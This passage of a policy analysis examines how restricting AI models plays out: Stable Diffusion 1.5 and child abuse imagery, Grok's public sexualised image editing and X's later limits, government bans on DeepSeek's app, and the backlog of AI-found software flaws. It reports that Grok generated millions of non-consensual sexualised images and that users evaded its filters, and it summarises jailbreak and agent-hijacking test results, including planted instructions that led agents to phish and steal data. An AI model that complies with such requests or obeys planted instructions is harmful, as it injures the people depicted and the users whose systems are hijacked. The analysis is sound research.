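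Offenders depend on other people's work, so the base model that new projects use matters a good deal. According to Thorn, the derivatives offenders favour mostly come from hobbyists and informal groups, not companies. If hobbyists moved to a base model that was harder to misuse, offenders would eventually be left with ageing tools. That is the best argument for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 from public sites even though copies survive. The argument depends on the next base model being harder to misuse, which Thorn doubts. It thinks that even if the original developers had cleaned their data and followed other good practices, the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had done the same.

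The effect of removing a model also depends on hosting platforms acting together. When one platform, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, 404 Media later reported. Harris and Willner want every platform to remove models known to have been trained on abuse images, and to refuse to host them again until they are rebuilt without that material. A coordinated removal would at least make newcomers search longer. It would inconvenience honest users fairly little, since other image generators are easy to get, although people with old projects built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have to redo some work.

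### Abuse images since the removal

Two years later, the amount of AI-generated abuse imagery is still growing. The IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more such images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the totals at 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The number of videos the IWF identified rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*.

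The IWF counts only what it finds, so part of the increase could reflect more searching or more reports from the public. In Thorn's earlier samples from offender communities, however, photorealistic AI images made up about 1% of the abuse files in June 2023 and still did when Thorn updated the analysis the following year. But the share of AI images that looked like photographs rose from 66% to 82.8%.

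The totals might have risen faster without Runway's removal, but its effect must have been small compared with whatever is driving the growth. The IWF counts images and videos, not the models that made them, so we can't tell from its totals whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 has lost ground among offenders. But the model makes still pictures, and most of the new videos probably came from newer tools. Offenders would probably still have those tools even if every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared. The IWF's March announcement reported public support for a clampdown on "uncensored" tools in general, rather than on any single model.

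## Grok's image editing: restricting a tool that millions could reach

Apps for making fake nude pictures of real people were on sale years before Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began posting sexualised pictures in public. Some of these "nudify" apps charged $9.99 a month in December 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and hobbyists could make such pictures with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. If only the availability of equivalent tools mattered, adding or restricting Grok would have changed little.

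### Three million images in 11 days

X users can mention Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025 xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, let it edit pictures this way, and people began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days that began with Musk's post, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

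The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images to find out how many were sexualised. One identified images containing women, the other classified whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives the widely quoted figure of 3 million.

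With such a large sample, chance could change that total by only about 1%. The definition matters much more, because the Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, men included. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess consent, so the total probably includes some images of people who asked Grok to edit their own pictures. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

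Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, compared Grok with other sources of sexualised images. Grok's account posted about 6,700 of them an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The figure for the five other leading sites was 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026).

This comparison probably exaggerates Grok's lead, because nudify sites usually deliver pictures privately, so researchers can't count them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 such sites, with over 40 million visitors a month. If one visitor in ten made a single picture, the sites would produce about 1.5 million in 11 days, or half the Center's figure for Grok. But Grok reached its total within weeks of getting the feature, and it posted the results publicly.

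### Four costs removed at once

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that someone making such a picture used to have to get hold of a capable tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could make and post the picture with a single public reply.

Each of the old steps must have put some people off. To use a nudify site, people had to know that such sites existed and choose one, and many sites charge after a few free pictures, though sometimes only $1 each. Running an open-weight image model takes some skill. Grok was free, was in an app its users already had open, and needed only a short sentence. It also posted the picture in the victim's own thread, where the victim and their followers could see it, while customers of a nudify site had to find their own audience.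 In *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics reports that 95% of the requests it collected were replies to other people's posts.

Because the pictures were public, they also advertised the tool, and anyone who saw one could copy the request that had produced it. A picture that only a nudify service's customer sees does not attract new users.

This would explain why the number of images rose 14-fold while the kind of image changed much less. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge. People in minimal attire already appeared in 53% of them, between the two shares that later counts found. Far more people learned on 31 December that Grok would undress people in pictures, but it does not seem to have become much better at doing so that day. A change in Grok's behaviour did matter earlier in December.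 According to Fortune (2026), the problem grew rapidly when Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter other people's pictures.

Public posting also makes each picture more harmful. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that people who ask for such pictures often want to humiliate the target publicly. A victim may never learn of a picture that stays on a stranger's computer.

### How far public output fell

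Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. California began investigating on 14 January.

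X then announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, it also promised to block users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal.

Measurements by several groups help show the effect of the restriction. Oh's count from before the paywall appears in NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. The later count is less certain because it comes from an unsigned summary, The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*.

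| Measure of Grok's public output | Before the paywall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images per hour (Oh) | 7,751 on 7 January | roughly 1,500 |
| Images showing people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | 53% | below 10% by 13–14 January |
| Images made for verified users (AI Forensics) | 22% | nearly all |
| Image conversations with a sexualised picture made on request (Fontana and colleagues) | no figure | about 3%, February to March |

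Oh's uncertain figure of 1,500 images an hour fits the data on verified users fairly well. If verified users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the rate would have fallen from 7,751 images an hour to about 1,700. The paywall therefore seems to have removed most of the people who weren't already paying, and few of them can have subscribed, although it cost only $8 a month. However, NBC News found on the first morning that the account had largely stopped sexualising identifiable people, which is hard to reconcile with Oh's figure.

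A paywall reduces the number of pictures but has no obvious effect on what they show. The drop in the share showing minimal attire therefore suggests that X had also begun to filter requests, apparently before announcing it.

The 3% figure can't be compared with the Center's 65% because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture and Grok complied. An AI model examined 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image and flagged 2,643. One researcher checked these and confirmed 1,526. The researchers also have no data from before the restrictions, but their figure shows that abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied, after both restrictions had taken effect.

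Tech Brew (2026) reported that some users had found ways round the paywall within hours. Later, others got past the filters by asking for small changes to clothing or poses, or for outfits the filters didn't cover. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* described dozens of recent sexual deepfakes on X, though none of the women in them were naked and the total appeared to have "decreased significantly" since January.

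The restrictions did not remove pictures that Grok had already posted. The Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Grok in private

The easiest substitutes for Grok's public account were Grok's app, its website and a private tab on X, where users could still undress people in images without paying on 9 January. AI Forensics found that pictures from Grok's separate image generator were far more explicit than the public ones, with full nudity and sexual acts.

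After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with prompts that described real kinds of abuse. Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok's own site.

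The fall in public output is much better established than any fall in total output, because some people who lost the public tool may have moved to the private one, where outsiders can't count what they made. Oh told NBC News in April that Grok was still the world's largest generator of non-consensual synthetic nudity and probably produced more than all other nudify tools combined. But Oh's research was still under way, and the private output of both Grok and the nudify sites is largely hidden.

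It is also unclear whether dedicated nudify sites gained users. The figure of 40 million monthly visitors is a single count from around the time of the restrictions, so we can't tell from it whether traffic changed. Traffic was fairly steady before the surge. The news outlet Indicator reported that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Even good monthly figures would be a poor test of whether the restrictions moved users to these sites, because someone who wanted a private picture in January didn't need to leave Grok to make it.

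### Pressure on nudify sites and forums

Better evidence on displacement comes from MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake pornography that closed in May 2025 after losing a service provider it depended on. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimates the combined effect of these two events on three other forums. It uses activity in each forum's other pornography sections to predict how the fake or AI-generated section would have grown without them.

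All three forums were more active than predicted. One had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. A 4chan board where most threads ask others to make fake sexual images had about 3,300 more posts a week.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved to other sites instead of stopping. Some of it probably did move, but MrDeepfakes seems too small to explain the whole increase. It had 1,880 contributors over its lifetime, while the excess on the first forum alone totals about 2,550 over 23 weeks. A person who stopped posting for two months and came back could be counted twice in that total. The rise on that forum also began in March, before the House vote and the closure. Demand was probably growing anyway, perhaps because the tools were improving.

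Nudify sites have also survived pressure on their suppliers. In a sample of 85 sites, Indicator found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services for 62, and that 53 let customers log in with a Google account. A company that withdrew those services could inconvenience many sites at once, but the sites can change suppliers. Many already route payments through cryptocurrency firms while displaying the logos of ordinary payment companies. beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* quotes Indicator's judgment that legal action and moderation had closed some sites but that the business overall was "remarkably resilient". Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, had nearly 2 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier in the year.

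App stores have had some success in making nudify apps harder to find. Researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found them in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer turned them up in June. This should mainly affect newcomers, because about 52% of visits to the ten largest nudify websites came from people going straight to the address. Indicator also reports that the most popular services seem to have many repeat customers.

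Newcomers can also find image-editing tools on Hugging Face, which run in a web browser and so take no more skill to use than Grok did. In June, AI Forensics asked the site's most popular ones to make an AI-generated woman topless, and seven of the nine leading models complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73% of the requests the researchers monitored were sexual.

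Other files on the site are small add-ons that each make an image model produce a likeness of a particular person. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen from a single uploader, aimed at politicians and other prominent figures, including sitting members of Congress and a leading American judge. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, and it had removed some similar files after investigations the previous year, but many were still there.

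The ability therefore remained easy to get after Grok was restricted. But users have to go looking for these other tools, and none of them automatically posts the result under the victim's photograph.

The European Union has since tried to deal with the substitutes together. Its ban on nudify tools, which was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, also covers general AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images, as AI Forensics explains. If regulators can enforce the ban against foreign sites, people would have fewer easy alternatives when any one tool closes.

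### People who will look for a tool anyway

Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, objected that X had simply put the abuse behind a paywall. It accepted that the paywall might "marginally reduce volume" and make users easier to trace, but said the change let X profit from harm. Public output seems to have fallen much more than marginally. The charity's objection is stronger for users who have a particular victim in mind. Requesters on the 4chan board often described their targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner is unlikely to give up over $8 or the time it takes to find another site.

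Heavy users remained on X as well. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 users who made repeat requests accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. We would expect this pattern if casual users had left and persistent ones had stayed, but without earlier data we can't tell whether abuse was already this concentrated.

How much this weakens the case for the restriction depends on how much of the harm determined users cause. Suppose they make a fifth of the pictures, and each of their pictures does ten times as much harm as a casual user's. They would then cause about 71% of the harm, and a restriction that stopped every casual user, but nobody else, would remove only about 29%. At the rate of early January, however, that 29% would come from 2.4 million pictures every 11 days. Many of the people in them would be private individuals.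 Fontana and colleagues classed nearly a quarter of the targets in their sample this way, though their AI model identified a target's public role correctly only about half the time.

The restriction was worth making even if it barely affected the most determined abusers. Making the tool public had created much of the demand for it, and few of the people who used it on impulse seem to have been willing to pay. X could also act against the persistent users who remained by identifying and banning the nine accounts behind a fifth of the confirmed cases, an option nobody has with a downloaded model.

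## DeepSeek's app: banning the service while the weights stay available

X can ban Grok's worst abusers because it hosts the model, but hosting also lets a company read and keep whatever ordinary users type. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 model both as a free chatbot on its own servers and as weights that anyone could download. Several governments then restricted the chatbot. They could not recall the weights, but they worried most about DeepSeek's access to what users typed into the chatbot.

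### Italy and South Korea restrict the chatbot

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its launch. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, contacted the two companies that provided it, they replied on 30 January 2025 that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered the companies the same day to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, describes the restriction as immediate and definitive, and attributes it to the companies' lack of transparency about how they handled data.

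The app was already missing from Italian app stores, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. But Italians were still using the web version, so the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, held that European law applied. Its order targeted the use of people's data rather than the app, so it formally protected existing users as well as new ones. That protection depended on the cooperation of companies that had just denied the Garante had any authority over them.

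South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a narrower measure, under which new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*). Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had acknowledged neglecting some of the country's data protection rules.

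People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone, as ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes. An official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* said that "due to the nature of the internet, blocking is not easy." The commission could only ask these users to keep personal information out of their prompts.

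The suspension therefore did not stop DeepSeek from receiving its existing users' data. It was probably more useful as a bargaining tool. The commission promised that the app could return once DeepSeek complied with Korean privacy law, and downloads resumed in April. A host that wants new customers has a reason to change how it handles data, and any improvement also helps its existing customers. Regulators cannot bargain this way over weights that people have already downloaded.

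### Bans on government devices

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on government computers that February because of worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Each ministry runs its own network, so it could cut off existing users, which the privacy regulator had found difficult to do.

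The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. It told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the department's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has broad powers to access private companies' systems, and US officials' prompts could give the Chinese government useful intelligence. DHS also cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

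All of those reasons concern the service or the app, except for a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Yet the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, apparently including products that run entirely on American servers, to which most of the department's reasons do not apply.

A broad rule has a practical advantage, since an agency may not know whether a supplier's tool sends requests to DeepSeek or runs its own copy of the model. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says tracking such products is a major challenge. Agencies could apply for exceptions, for example if removing a product would disrupt a critical function. The order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek.

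### The same weights on another server

A company can use DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's servers by running the weights on its own machines or paying a Western cloud company to run them. DeepSeek then receives no data from that use, so the Chinese authorities can't demand any from it. The cloud company may still be able to read the prompts, but it is subject to different courts.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. These contain a great deal of personal information, none of which Airbnb has to send to China. Airbnb also had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

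When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the models that remained available reduced what the suspension could achieve. With DeepSeek, the surviving copies make the service easier to give up, because users can keep the model's abilities without it. Switching to a copy on a server they trust stops the flow of data to China. Opening DeepSeek's website in a browser does not, and that must have been the easiest substitute for South Koreans who couldn't download the app. Few individuals can run a model as large as R1 at home, so companies benefit more than consumers from the surviving copies.

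### Risks that stay with the weights

Moving a model to another server doesn't change how it behaves. CAISI measured some of DeepSeek's faults in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that the models' poor security and censorship may endanger developers, consumers and American national security. The main figures appear in BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*:

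- **Jailbreaks:** DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.
- **Hijacking:** Malicious prompts were 12 times as likely to take control of agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 as of agents running American models.
- **Slanted answers:** DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives at four times the rate of American models.

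The jailbreak result matters more for a business that offers the model to the public than for determined criminals, who can remove the model's refusals anyway. A customer might use a jailbreak to get harmful output, though the business can at least add its own filters.

Running DeepSeek's weights on an American server leaves part of the data risk in place, because an AI agent that uses them can be hijacked. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has planted there instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malicious software and stole data. The weights can't send a company's files to Beijing by themselves, but a hijacked agent with access to those files might send them to a thief.

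The slant matters more for some tasks than others. It could mislead an official who asks about Taiwan, but it will seldom affect the summary of a complaint about a holiday flat. A company can also retrain the model to correct a slant it knows about.

Hidden flaws are harder to correct. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the congressional investigation that also covered Airbnb. This could be deliberate or a side effect of training the models to avoid such subjects. A buyer who tested only ordinary programming requests would miss it.

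CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to choose American models over Chinese ones, and the versions it tested are now more than a year old. But in 2026, AISI's testers got past the refusals of DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro with little difficulty.

Restrictions on the app did not stop the models from spreading. CAISI found that worldwide use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The Italian and South Korean regulators had acted over personal data and were not trying to prevent that growth.

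### A proposal to bar Chinese models from federal work

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article in The Record (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want to bar the models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process.

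Smalley also reports their warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The warning seems to rest on a comparison with the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American telephone networks installed because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) give a shorter estimate for AI models in their foreword, where they write that replacement "can take months of work".

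The food delivery company DoorDash, which had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. One company's estimate doesn't show how long a whole economy would need, but changing a model should usually be easier than replacing radios on thousands of towers.

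Finding the models may be the harder part. The chairmen point out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer identified it. A federal contractor who used Cursor could therefore have broken such a bar without knowing. The chairmen also propose a standard for recording where models come from and a list of the AI components in each product. A bar on contract work would be hard to enforce without records like these.

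The table compares a ban on DeepSeek's service with a bar that also keeps its models out of government systems.

| Risk | Who is harmed | Ban on the service alone | Government bar on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored in China | people and organisations using the service | removes the risk for those who also give up the website | adds nothing for copies on trusted servers |
| Hijacked agents | organisations running the agents | no effect on those who switch to the weights | reduces the risk in government systems |
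| Slanted answers and insecure code | people relying on the output | no effect on those who switch to the weights | reduces the risk in government systems |
| Help with crime | the criminals' victims | little effect | almost no effect |

A ban on government use can work even though every copy of the weights survives, because it is meant to protect the organisation that adopts it. An agency that stops using an easily hijacked model makes its own systems safer, whatever others do with that model, but it needs a better replacement. CAISI's results suggest that American models were much harder to hijack, and CAISI found one that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. If a Chinese model is the cheapest good option, the government has to decide whether the extra security of an alternative is worth the higher price.

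A bar on the models is broader than necessary to stop data from being sent to China. A rule about where agencies may send their prompts would address that risk and still let them run the weights on their own servers. Only the risks of hijacking, slanted answers and hidden flaws could justify barring the weights as well, and agencies could test for the first two before deciding. The possibility of hidden flaws is the best reason for a blanket rule, since ordinary tests may not find them.

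John Moolenaar, who heads one of the two committees, doesn't make this distinction. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he calls DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model" and asks Congress to ban all models from foreign adversaries in federal systems. The chairmen also criticize DeepSeek for allegedly distilling American models. That may be a good reason to deny the company business, but it doesn't make the model less safe to use.

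Officials have discussed a milder measure for private companies. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would be meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without a new restriction. But a notice that gave only the model's country of origin would not distinguish Airbnb from a company that sends its customers' messages to China. Customers would learn more if the notice also named the host and the servers' country.

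The chairmen's fear of long-term dependence on China is partly a fear that China, too, could withdraw models. They say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. But neither China nor the United States can recall published weights, so Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it has. It would lose only later versions, though that loss would matter more each year as its copies became outdated.

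These bans do little to stop criminals. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Three South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year and a half earlier. Even if every bank had done the same, the attacker could still have used the model against them.

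## What users keep: software flaws and biological know-how

If every copy of that DeepSeek model had been deleted the day after the bank attacks, the attacker would still have had whatever the model had already found. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove what users have already learned from it, but some of that knowledge goes out of date. A software flaw is no use to an attacker once every affected system has been fixed, while instructions for a laboratory procedure can stay correct for decades.

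### How knowledge of a flaw goes out of date

Someone who uses a model to find a flaw in software can exploit it in secret or report it to the maintainers. If they report it, the maintainers have to confirm the flaw, then write and publish a patch, and users have to install it. Until then, an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it on any computer that doesn't have the patch.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a public ledger of those it reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Those figures come from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After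 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

However, the figure of 217 is too low, because Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws on its own dashboard for which maintainers have released a patch. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). An earlier version of the dashboard, which Coopersmith shared with a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), gives a starting point for comparison.

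| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Not yet patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled in just over five months. Maintainers patched a little more than three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported anything new.

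The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. He decided that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

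### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are recorded. VulnCheck estimates that they had exploited about 1.4% of those recorded in 2026, or 1,363, by mid-November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). They seem no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that they exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

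If 1.4% of the unpatched flaws in the table were eventually exploited, that would be about 62 flaws, or about 20 at the lower rate for Anthropic's own discoveries. Most flaws that a model's users learn about may therefore never hurt anyone, but nobody can tell in advance which few dozen will be exploited. One flaw in a popular program can also expose thousands of organisations.

The 1.4% figure is a poor guide to what an attacker will do with a privately discovered flaw. It covers publicly listed flaws, most of which were not found by people planning a crime. Someone who asks a model for a way into a particular company's network presumably already intends to use the answer. The figure also omits undetected attacks.

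Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because it shows other attackers where the flaw was. AI can help them work backwards from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Greig (2026) reports in *The Record* that Google's threat researchers have found hackers are getting better at this. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

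Some attacks come much sooner. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, after publishing a batch of newly recorded flaws in it. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours and made more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. A clinic that waited a month to update its software would have been exposed to these attacks throughout, whether or not the attackers had used AI.

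### What a withdrawal does to the backlog

A withdrawal stops people from using that model to find more flaws, but it doesn't repair any they already know about. The delay helps only if maintainers keep fixing flaws in the meantime. At the average pace between May and November, they would have patched about 60 of the flaws Anthropic reported during the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, or about 4% of those still unpatched in late May. Six months at the same pace would clear about 13% of the November backlog.

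The repairs also have to cover the flaws that attackers know about. When an attacker keeps a discovery secret, maintainers will fix the flaw only if someone else finds it too. A defender who searches the same code with the same model seems likely to find many of the same flaws.

Anthropic's ledger offers some support for this. More than a fifth of its entries, 1,654, are duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. In these cases, its models reported the same flaw again. Garrity took them instead as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Some duplicates could be several symptoms of one flaw noticed in a single search, but there are enough of them to suggest that repeated searches overlap a good deal. That overlap is a reason to let defenders keep a model after withdrawing it from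 the public.

If defenders lose the model as well, as they did for two weeks in June, the effect on repairs depends on what was already delaying them. In open-source software, the main cause of delay is a shortage of people. Anthropic described the bottleneck as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". By November it had about 28,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and that it had not yet sent to maintainers. Reviewers could have spent months on that list even if no model had found anything new.

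Maintainers would still lose some help with checking reports and writing patches, though that help may be limited for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely while keeping the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked one route of attack but left another open. The test didn't include easier flaws, and the researchers still think models can be useful under the supervision of skilled engineers.

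A company with enough engineers to patch flaws quickly probably loses more than a small volunteer project when its supply of new findings stops. Microsoft's October release, for example, covered 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The claim that a shutdown hurts defenders is therefore more convincing for large software companies, at least over a few weeks, though a long shutdown would eventually hurt volunteer projects too.

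Security researchers at Cisco Talos, whose work Hinton describes, expect the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, a year of steady repairs could make much of what attackers have learned useless, though programmers will keep adding new flaws and some organisations never install patches.

### Findings that nobody released

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods, so the announcement gave their users nothing to keep. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

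Secrecy makes more sense here than for an ordinary software flaw because the repair takes much longer. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so maintainers can't fix them by correcting a few lines of code. Every system that relies on the affected cryptography has to move to something else, such as the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will presumably take longer. If the companies had released the models and people had used them to work out the methods, those people would have kept an attack that might work for years, even after the models were withdrawn.

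If the weaknesses let someone decrypt messages, changing the cryptography won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. It is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses allow decryption.

Keeping the methods secret doesn't stop others from finding them. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third with a similarly capable model might well do the same. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer cited in the statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcement may even encourage adversaries, since they now know there is something to find. But it also gave most organisations more reason to hurry.

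Secrecy also prevents defenders from checking how serious the weaknesses are or working out which of their systems to replace first. Keeping the method secret was probably still the right choice, because publishing a method, like publishing weights, can't be undone.

### Written instructions and hands-on skill in biology

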